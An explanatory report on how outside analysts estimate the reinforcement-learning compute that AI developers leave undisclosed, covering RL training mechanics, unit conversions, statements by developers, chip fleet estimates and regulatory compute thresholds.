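# How outsiders estimate the reinforcement learning compute that AI developers do not disclose

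## What is RL compute, and why does it have to be estimated from outside?

RL compute is the amount of computing an AI developer uses in the reinforcement learning (RL) stage of training a language model. In that stage, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. RL is central to making "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI's o1, previewed in 2024, popularized the term "reasoning model".

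The leading AI developers disclose little about how much computing they use for reinforcement learning. Outsiders therefore estimate it from chip counts, release dates, token counts, benchmark scores and the few models whose makers publish details. Much of this work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The model stores what it learns in its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the training software adjusts slightly at every step.

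Many developers then fine-tune the model to imitate full written solutions to problems. Another model often writes those solutions, a practice called distillation. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, as Epoch AI points out, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning learned from OpenAI's o3-mini. A distilled model can score well on benchmarks with little RL of its own, so high scores are weak evidence of a large RL run.

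In the RL stage the model has no written solution to copy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up, which divides the chips into generators and trainers. The generators run the current model on a batch of 48 mathematics problems and produce 16 complete attempts at each. An attempt is a rollout, and the number of attempts per problem is the group size. Each rollout receives a score, and the software compares that score with the average for its group:

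advantage of a rollout = its score − mean score of its group

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 rollouts succeed. The mean score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. The trainers update the weights to make the tokens in the successful rollouts more probable and the tokens in the failed ones less probable. They then send the new weights to the generators, and the cycle repeats. The longest run in the study went through 7,400 updates.

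Much of this compute goes to generating text. In the standard set-up, a rollout can run to 12,288 tokens of thinking and 2,048 of solution, so a batch of 768 rollouts can reach 11 million tokens. When all sixteen attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update, though the chips have run just as long. RL compute includes all of this generation, whether or not it contributes to an update, as well as the updates themselves.

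### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

Estimates come in three units. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total for a training run measures how much arithmetic it involved. A GPU-hour is one graphics processing unit (GPU) reserved for one hour, whether or not it is computing. Dollar figures are usually GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price.

Converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires the chip's rated speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed that the run really achieves:

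FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × rated speed × utilisation

Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the rated speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database of models. Take a server with eight H100s that runs for 125 hours. That makes 1,000 GPU-hours, or $2,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. At 30% utilisation the server performs 1,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Larger sums scale in proportion:

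| H100-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | FLOP at 30% utilisation | FLOP at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 3.6 × 10^20 |
| 500,000 | $1 million | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| 50 million | $100 million | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| 500 million | $1 billion | 5.4 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

The last column is included because RL probably uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining on H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same rated speed but slower memory and connections. For RL, they give 5–20% in the body of the article and 1–10% in its appendix, which suggests how uncertain the figure is. This uncertainty affects cost estimates,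 because 10^24 FLOP of RL costs about $1.9 million at 30% utilisation and $11 million at 5%.

A statement that RL took some percentage of pretraining means little unless the reader knows whether it compares chip time or FLOP. Khatri and colleagues put the RL run of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1, at 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining's chip time. If the RL run had a third of pretraining's utilisation, it would have used only 1.25% as many FLOP as pretraining.

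### The RL stage, the final run and the research behind it

People use "training compute" to mean three different quantities, and often confuse them. RL compute, in the strict sense, covers only the RL stage of the final training run, the run that produces the released model. The compute for the whole final run also includes pretraining and fine-tuning. Research compute includes all of this plus experiments, failed runs, synthetic data generation and models that are never released.

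The study by Khatri and colleagues is a small example of the difference between the compute for one run and for a whole project. Its largest single run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and the project took more than 400,000. Two accurate figures for the compute used in "the RL" could therefore differ by a factor of four. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for a minority of research and development spending on compute.

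The relevant quantity depends on the question. Studying how ability grows with training requires the compute of the run itself, while estimating how much compute it takes to reach the frontier first requires the research total, which includes many experiments that a competitor who already knows what works can skip. When a developer says it used "ten times more training compute", it may be unclear which quantity it means. Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders do not know how OpenAI measures the training compute of its reasoning models.

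Even the strict definition can leave out RL compute that contributed to a model. If a company uses a heavily RL-trained model to generate worked examples for training its successor, the successor benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own RL stage. The company could run a modest RL stage after training on these examples and truthfully report a small figure.

### Bounds, best guesses and factors of ten

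An upper bound is a figure that the true value cannot exceed if the stated assumptions hold. Suppose a company had at most 10,000 H100s for an RL run and at most 50 days to use them. That allows 12 million GPU-hours, so if utilisation was no higher than 30%, the run used at most 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The bound is not an estimate of the compute actually used, because the run may have used a tenth of the chips for half the time. The bound also does not hold if the company had rented chips that outsiders did not know about.

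A lower bound is a figure that the true amount of compute cannot fall below. For example, if a developer reveals that the model generated at least a certain number of tokens during RL, the run used at least the compute needed to generate them. A best guess is the value an estimator thinks most likely, and it is not much use without a range around it.

These ranges are wide because each estimate multiplies several uncertain inputs. If the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilisation are each uncertain by a factor of three, the product can be wrong by a factor of 27 when all three errors point the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, which reduces the combined uncertainty to a factor of about 7 (3^√3). Estimators therefore work in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and take midpoints on that scale, so the midpoint between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP is 10^24, rather than the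 arithmetic mean of about 5 × 10^24.

Epoch AI labels an estimate in its database "confident" if it expects, with 90% probability, that the true value lies within a factor of 3, "likely" for a factor of 10 and "speculative" for a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. A speculative estimate of 10^25 FLOP covers a range from about 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26. At the prices and utilisation used above, a run at the low end would cost $600,000 and one at the high end more than $570 million.

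### What developers publish

Frontier AI companies publish benchmark scores, occasional charts of relative compute and occasional remarks about spending, such as one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in January 2025. They seldom publish the GPU-hours, token counts or model sizes that would let outsiders calculate RL compute. When Epoch AI surveyed the field in 2025, DeepSeek was the main exception among frontier developers. Some makers of open models disclose more than the frontier companies. Nvidia gave the H100-hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra's RL stage, and Microsoft gave the number of updates, problems and rollouts for Phi-4-reasoning.

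Stock market listings are another source of information. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending on compute when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu, who used those filings, still found in March 2026 that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and they expected further listings to help. But a prospectus reports a company's spending over a period, so an outsider has to guess how much of it went to the RL stage of one model.

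### Why the missing number matters

Forecasters want to know how much compute RL uses because that affects how long RL can keep growing faster than the rest of training. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth this fast must end once the RL stage is about as large as the largest training runs overall, because those grow only about fourfold a year.

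When RL compute catches up with the frontier depends on where it starts. RL compute growing tenfold every four months gains three orders of magnitude a year, while a frontier growing fourfold a year gains 0.6, so the gap closes by 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. RL compute would catch up in five months if it started a factor of ten below the frontier, and in fifteen if it started a factor of a thousand below. Epoch AI guessed that RL compute, starting near DeepSeek-R1's level, would catch up by 2026. If the largest RL runs have reached the frontier, any further gains at the old pace have to come from better methods and data, or from much larger overall budgets.

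Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

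The threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a summary of an internal note that the news service MLex had seen, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year.

RL counts towards a model's total training compute under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), although their annex on compute does not name it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The annex tells providers to include all computing that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which covers the trainers' work. Providers must also count the compute used to generate training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples they discard. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates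 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. On a natural reading, this includes rollouts, even discarded ones. Providers may leave out failed experiments, evaluations, the training of separate reward models that score the rollouts, and the original training of any model they distil from.

The size of the RL stage doesn't affect whether the very largest models cross the threshold, because their pretraining alone exceeds 10^25 FLOP, but it matters for models nearer the threshold. A model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining stays under if its RL stage took 10^24 and crosses if it took 3 × 10^24. The provider can tell which case applies, and the guidelines ask for an estimate accurate to within 30%. An outsider's best guess may be off by a factor of ten, which is too imprecise to distinguish the two cases.

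Notification doesn't necessarily fill the gap either. Providers send their figure to the Commission, not to the public, and the guidelines call for the cumulative total and the method behind it, with no separate figure for RL. A provider that expects to cross the threshold should notify before the large pretraining run starts, when the RL stage is still a plan.

California's SB 53 (enacted in 2025) sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations and expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, identifies which companies to cover as one of the early design choices for California. Where coverage depends on total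 compute, anyone checking a company's claim to fall below the threshold has to estimate its RL compute too.

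## What have developers said about their RL spending?

Developers have made a few remarks about RL spending in essays, launch posts and interviews. The best known gives dollar figures. Most of the others give only a ratio between two models, or the share of a model's compute that went into its later training, so outsiders need another source to work out the absolute amount.

### Amodei's million dollars

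The dollar figures come from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1. He said that spending on RL was still "small for all players" and added: "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains." He also said that companies were working quickly to raise that spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. At 10–30% utilisation, $1 million buys roughly 2–5 × 10^23 FLOP.

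People often repeat Amodei's sentence as a statement of what RL runs cost. In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a May 2025 interview with two Anthropic researchers, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled Amodei writing something like "We're only spending $1 million on RL". *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, a news report in The Decoder, credits Amodei with the view that investing $1 million is enough for major progress. Amodei's sentence is about the gain from a tenfold increase, and he doesn't tie either amount to a particular model or company.

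The two amounts may not describe any real run. A few paragraphs earlier, Amodei explains scaling with openly invented numbers: a $1M model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10M model 40% and a $100M model 60%. The RL sentence also uses round figures that differ by a factor of ten. Epoch AI could not tell whether Amodei had a specific model in mind, such as o1, o3 or R1, or was speaking hypothetically. Even if he invented the amounts, the head of a company that was doing RL itself would be unlikely to pick $1 million to illustrate "huge gains" if the company's own runs already cost $50 million. Amodei also put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at a few tens of millions of dollars. A $1 million RL stage would be about 3% of a $30 million training cost, which fits the word "small".

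Sholto Douglas, who worked on scaling RL at Anthropic, came close to confirming the low figure in his interview with Patel. Patel asked why the company would spend only about a million dollars on RL when it was spending hundreds of millions on the base model, and Douglas did not dispute the premise. He said it was better to get the algorithm right before committing the compute, just as a spaceship that launches later with better technology can travel faster. RL suits this approach because a team can keep adding abilities to the same base model, whereas a mistake halfway through a pretraining run can ruin the run. Douglas did not expect spending to stay low for long. An employee may let a wrong number pass to avoid giving a confidential one, so his silence is poor evidence for the exact amount. His explanation is better evidence that spending had been low, since it would not make sense otherwise.

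Amodei had much less information about other companies. He had led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI (Willison, 2025), but he left years before o1. When discussing training costs, he wrote "I can only speak for Anthropic". He also wrote that outsiders could not determine everything about DeepSeek's models, that making R1 from its base model was "probably very cheap", and that R1 and o1 "appear to be at similar scale". His claim about "all players" therefore combines what he could see in Anthropic's accounts with what he inferred about other companies' spending, perhaps from what similar results would have cost Anthropic.

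Epoch AI more cautiously uses the essay to set an upper bound. If companies were still working towards spending hundreds of millions of dollars on RL, none had reached that amount, as far as Amodei knew. To convert this to FLOP, Epoch AI starts from DeepSeek-V3, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and cost around $6 million. Hundreds of millions of dollars is roughly a hundred times as much, so the bound is on the order of 10^26 FLOP.

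That conversion assumes RL uses chips as efficiently as pretraining, which is doubtful. A budget of $200 million buys 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation but only 3.6 × 10^25 at 10%. If the remark rules out spending on that scale, it probably also rules out some runs well below 10^26 FLOP.

The bound still spans three orders of magnitude, from $0.1 million to $100 million, and it holds only for January 2025. OpenAI had announced o3 by then but did not release it until April, and Amodei's essay mentions o1 but not o3. Applying the bound to o3 requires assuming that Amodei had some idea of what it cost and that OpenAI did not add much RL between the announcement and the release. Epoch AI concluded that o1's RL compute was below the scale of the largest training runs and that o3's "most likely" was too.

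### OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3

The tenfold figure comes from a chart in OpenAI's o3 livestream that plotted scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute. OpenAI gave no absolute figure for either model, and the presenters did not explain what the compute axis covered.

Epoch AI thinks the axis shows RL compute because of the points at the chart's left-hand end. The earliest version of o1 on the chart has four orders of magnitude less compute than the final o3 and still scores about 25%. If the axis showed total compute and o3 had taken 10^26 FLOP, that early version would have been trained with only 10^22 FLOP, and a model that small would probably fail at competition mathematics. OpenAI would also have had to build a series of o1 versions with most of their pretraining missing. If the axis shows RL compute, the points can be explained as checkpoints,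 which are copies of the model saved during the RL run.

OpenAI's written announcement, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), supports the same reading. It describes retracing the scaling path of the GPT models, "this time in RL", and pushing "an additional order of magnitude" in training compute. OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts was more direct in a May 2025 talk, preserved in a Chinese transcript, *九年內實現AGI?* (2025) ("AGI within nine years?"). He said that the training shown in the equivalent chart for o1 was reinforcement learning.

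There is also an argument from arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report by a firm of chip and AI analysts, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Call the compute for that shared pretraining P. If the total for o3 were ten times the total for o1, then:

P + RL compute of o3 = 10 × (P + RL compute of o1)

RL compute of o3 = 9P + 10 × RL compute of o1

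The RL stage of o3 would have been more than nine times as large as its pretraining. A sketch in Roberts' talk makes this very unlikely. It showed GPT-4o as all pretraining, o1 with some RL added, o3 with perhaps a little more, and a distant future model with far more RL than anything else. Roberts called the sketch schematic, so measuring the bars would be pointless, but he also said it was directionally right. A tenfold rise in RL compute can look small in such a sketch if it starts low enough, for example from 0.5% of pretraining to 5%.

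Given an estimate for one of the two models, the ratio yields an estimate for the other. The table multiplies three assumed costs for o1 by ten and converts the results to H100-hours at $2 per hour.

| Assumed cost of o1's RL stage | Implied cost of o3's | o3 in FLOP at 30% utilisation | o3 in FLOP at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $1 million | 5.4 × 10^23 | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| $1 million | $10 million | 5.4 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 |
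| $10 million | $100 million | 5.4 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |

The calculation also works in reverse, so a cap of 10^26 FLOP on o3 would imply a cap of 10^25 FLOP on o1. All the uncertainty about one model's compute carries over to the other. The ratio adds a little more, because "an order of magnitude" could describe a factor of 7 or a factor of 14, but this is small compared with the uncertainty in o1's compute, which is a factor of a hundred.

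OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in the reasoning its models do at the time of use, as well as in training compute. If rollouts in training grew longer by the same factor, ten times the compute would produce roughly the same number of them. So o3 did not necessarily make ten times as many attempts at problems, which matters for estimates that start from a count of problems and rollouts.

### Claims about shares: xAI and Cursor

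xAI described its RL spending relative to pretraining when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. The announcement, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), refers to RL "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs. If RL took as much compute as pretraining, it made up half of the two stages' total. If xAI only meant that RL occupied as many chips, perhaps for a shorter time, the share could be far lower. Either way, turning the share into an amount requires an outside estimate of Grok 4's pretraining, because xAI gave no FLOP figure or run length. The company also reported "over an order of magnitude more compute" than before and a sixfold gain in efficiency, without making clear whether the first figure includes the second. If it does, a tenfold increase would need only about 1.7 times as much actual computing.

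Cursor, a coding tool since renamed Grok Build, has published more specific claims about its Composer models. In February 2026, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1. It added that post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, had used more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of the post-training was RL and "20x further" means twenty times as much compute, Composer 1's RL stage used more than 5% as much compute as pretraining. The announcement does not name the base model, so neither claim gives a figure in FLOP.

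Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and is known to be built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL" and the rest to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5. By those figures, Cursor used about 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15) as much compute as went into the base model.

RL accounts for only part of that addition. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writes that Cursor trained the previous version by continuing the base model's pretraining on code-heavy data and then running large-scale RL. Cursor also continued pretraining for Composer 2.5. The 85% figure is consistent with an RL stage that used about 2.8 times as much compute as went into the base model, if continued pretraining took half of the additional compute, or about 5.1 times as much, if it took a tenth.

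Cursor also reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The increase in compute may differ, because compute also depends on how many rollouts each task gets and how long they run. Some of Cursor's rollouts span hundreds of thousands of tokens. In the same announcement, Cursor says it plans to train a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using "10x more total compute", a figure that covers all stages of training.

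Cursor's claims are good evidence that post-training can use more compute than pretraining, but they can't easily be applied to OpenAI or Anthropic. Cursor took another developer's finished base model and put its own resources into making it better at coding. A company that also does the largest pretraining runs would need a far bigger RL stage for RL to make up the same share of its training compute.

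### What OpenAI and Anthropic staff said in 2026

People at the two companies now say more in interviews about what RL is for than about how much of it they do. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* records an interview with the co-lead of the team that does the final post-training run for OpenAI's main models. Dubois said that the team trains on "a massive number of GPUs". He would not give specifics when asked how long the process took for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had just released, but he said that cycles of work range from months down to days and that post-training, the last stage, moves fastest. He also said that OpenAI had taken methods it developed for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming, and applied them to messier everyday work. A wider range of tasks gives a company more ways to use RL compute, but Dubois did not say how much more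 OpenAI was using.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for RL like those for pretraining. Amodei replied that Anthropic saw the same pattern in RL as in pretraining, across a wide variety of tasks and not only mathematics contests. That gives Anthropic a reason to keep spending more, and it is consistent with the forecast of hundreds of millions and billions of dollars in Amodei's essay a year earlier, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic had reached those sums.

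### Five questions to ask about a remark

New remarks appear every few months, and most of them need some work before they can go into an estimate.

1. What is the unit? Dollars have to be converted into FLOP, a ratio needs a figure for one of the two models, and a share needs a figure for pretraining. Numbers of chips or tasks are not amounts of compute at all.

2. What does it cover? It could be the RL stage of the final run, all post-training, the whole run, or a company's entire RL programme with its experiments. Amodei's "amount being spent" on RL could mean either a single run or the programme. Journalists have read xAI's tenfold increase in two ways. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took it as ten times the RL compute of Grok 3, while *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* took it as ten times the processing power for all of training.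 The difference is large. If RL had been 5% of pretraining for Grok 3 and pretraining stayed the same, ten times the RL would raise the total by only 43%.

3. When was it true? At the pace of OpenAI's step from o1 to o3, a $1 million run in January 2025 would have a $1 billion successor by January 2026. Nobody has shown that spending grew so fast, but the sum explains why a remark about early 2025 is little use for a model of 2026.

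4. How would the speaker know? Executives and researchers can see their own company's figures and have to guess at everyone else's. Even Cursor's 85% depends partly on Moonshot's compute, which Cursor presumably took from published information or estimated for itself.

5. What does the speaker gain? Amodei was arguing for export controls on chips. His case is stronger if RL was cheap enough in January 2025 for DeepSeek to catch up, and about to become so expensive that access to chips would decide who stayed ahead. Cursor builds on another company's model and has a reason to stress how much it added. Such motives don't make a claim false, but they affect which true figures a company chooses to publish. Roberts told his audience that OpenAI's communications team had blacked out his slides about the company's plans.

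At the Grok 4 launch in July 2025, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba said that Colossus had made it possible to use ten times more RL compute than any rival model, according to R&D World. The claim's unit (a ratio), scope (RL) and date are reasonably clear. Ba was in a position to know xAI's figure, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not published theirs, and a large multiple made good publicity for the launch. Dividing an estimate for Grok 4 by ten would therefore not give a reliable limit on o3's RL compute. At most, an estimator can conclude that xAI believed its RL run was unusually large.

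## How much RL compute could fit between two releases?

An RL run cannot use more computing than the developer's chips can do in the time available. Outsiders can estimate the number of chips, and the gap between two releases limits the time, provided the developer trained the second model after releasing the first. The ceiling is then:

maximum RL compute = chips available × hours between releases × 3,600 seconds × rated speed × utilisation

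At 10% utilisation, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP in a month, so 100,000 of them perform about 2.6 × 10^25. The number of chips and the hours they ran are hard to determine, because companies seldom publish their chip counts, and they announce when a model is released but not when its training began.

### How many chips does a developer have?

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its computing capacity over several years. It reported that capacity as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the rated speed of a mixed fleet of chips.

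An H100 in a standard server draws 1,275 watts, including its share of the rest of the server. Networking and other equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. If OpenAI's 600 megawatts had powered only H100s at the end of 2024, OpenAI would have had about 413,000 of them. Epoch AI's median estimate of 384,000 is a little lower, which fits a fleet that still included older, less efficient A100s.

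For 2025 the mix of chips matters more. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts per chip but counts as 2.53 H100s, so a megawatt supports roughly 1,210 H100-equivalents if the chips are GB200s and only 690 if they are H100s. Epoch AI assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, which allows time for installation. On that assumption OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its computing capacity had grown about 4.5 times in a year, while its power had roughly tripled.

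The 90% intervals are 276,000–485,000 for the end of 2024 and 1.25–2.19 million for the end of 2025. Part of the uncertainty is about what OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they cover only the computing equipment. If they cover the whole building, including cooling, the power that reaches the chips is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. OpenAI also seems to have rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, which could put the 2024 figure off by up to 8%.

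OpenAI rents nearly all its chips, so its spending on cloud services provides a cross-check on the power figures. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these totals to estimate OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides that rate by the rental price of a chip. For 2025 the result is 1.64 million H100-equivalents (1.14–2.41 million), close to the power figure. For 2024 it is 506,000 (297,000–773,000), about a third higher than the power figure. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they need fewer assumptions, but the higher number is the safer upper bound.

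Epoch AI defines H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for an H100. The calculations here use the 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly half that. Multiplying the fleet by the 8-bit speed doubles the ceiling, which is right only for a run that uses 8-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of five developers' chip fleets at the end of 2025. The last column below shows how much compute each fleet could provide in a month if the developer used all of it for RL.

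| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | FLOP per month at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.2 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.6 × 10^26 |

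The evidence behind these rows varies widely. The SpaceXAI interval is narrow because the company kept most of its chips in two well-studied data centres in Memphis. Epoch AI bases its Anthropic estimate mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, and it allows for possible bias on OpenAI's part. Google and Meta own more chips than their AI laboratories use, and outsiders do not know how they divide them between frontier models, advertising systems and (in Google's case) cloud customers. Epoch AI's median assumption is that each laboratory gets about half of its parent's working chips, and it calls its Meta figure "pretty rough".

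Fleets can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1, which holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is equal to a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet a few months earlier, so an outsider who had not heard of the deal would have set the ceiling too low.

### The ceiling for o3

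OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024 and o3 on 16 April 2025, a gap of 132 days. Taking this as four months, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Four months is 2,920 hours.
2. The fleet of 384,000 H100-equivalents, running for 2,920 hours, provides 1.1 billion H100-hours.
3. At 10% utilisation of the 16-bit speed, 1.1 billion H100-hours yield 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

At $2 an hour, this would have cost $2.2 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, so it is very unlikely to have spent close to that much on the RL stage of one model. It also needed compute to run ChatGPT. The figure is useful only as an upper limit, and it is looser than the limit of about 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI derived from Amodei's essay.

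Even as an upper limit, the simple result needs some margin. OpenAI was adding chips throughout the period, and if its fleet grew steadily over 2025, the average between the two releases was about 20% above the figure for the end of 2024. A cautious estimator would start from the top of the 2024 interval, add that growth, use the full 132 days and assume 20% utilisation, the highest value that Denain and Wu consider for RL. This raises the limit to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the simple result.

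The number of chips OpenAI could have used for one job gives a tighter figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s to pretrain GPT-4.5, a very large model, in 2024. The estimate is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for four months would provide 290 million H100-hours, or about 10^26 FLOP at 10% utilisation.

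The cluster figure is a plausible size for a very large run. It would be an upper bound only if o3's RL had to stay in one data centre of that size, and OpenAI could have generated rollouts at several sites. RL is easier to spread out than pretraining because the chips that generate rollouts can work on separate problems and need a fresh copy of the weights only occasionally.

### How much of the R&D compute goes to final runs?

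At any given moment, a developer uses most of its chips for something other than the final training run. According to the best available figures, from Denain and Wu's study, final runs accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took R&D compute spending from the listing documents: $141 million for MiniMax over the year to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai over the year to June 2025. They compared this with the cost of the final training runs for the models each company released in a window starting and ending one quarter later, since companies pay for training some months before they release a model. They took the models' training compute mostly from Epoch AI's database. To convert that compute into dollars, they assumed a rental price of $1.50–$3.00 per GPU-hour and a range of utilisation,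 and ran 50,000 simulations with different combinations of the two.

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of a video model, Hailuo 02, which the study could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. If anything, that figure is too low, because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending excludes the cost of servers it owns.

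OpenAI's figure is based on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. They listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If the correct amount for research was $1 billion, the share for final runs would be 12%. Epoch AI has since said that it is unclear what the two entries mean.

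GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of OpenAI's 9.6%. The midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the model are about 63,000 H100s, 122 days and $2.12 per H100-hour, which multiply to about $390 million. All final runs together cost about $480 million, leaving roughly $90 million for GPT-4o, the Sora video model, o1, the version of o3 that OpenAI previewed in December and several smaller models.

Epoch AI had to assume the amount of RL compute rather than infer it from the compute left over. It assumed that RL for the o-series models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models, which it presumed to be GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o took 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP, the RL compute could be anywhere from 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This range isn't evidence of how much RL compute o3 used, because it rests on a percentage that the study assumed.

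Applying a share of 10% to the whole-fleet ceiling for o3 gives 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The three results compare as follows:

| Assumption about o3's RL stage | H100-hours | Cost at $2 per hour | FLOP at 10% utilisation | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It used the whole fleet for four months | 1.1 billion | $2.2 billion | 4 × 10^26 | Upper bound, if the inputs are right |
| It used a 100,000-chip cluster for four months | 290 million | $580 million | 1 × 10^26 | Guess at a very large run |
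| It used a tenth of the fleet's time | 110 million | $220 million | 4 × 10^25 | Guess from average spending |

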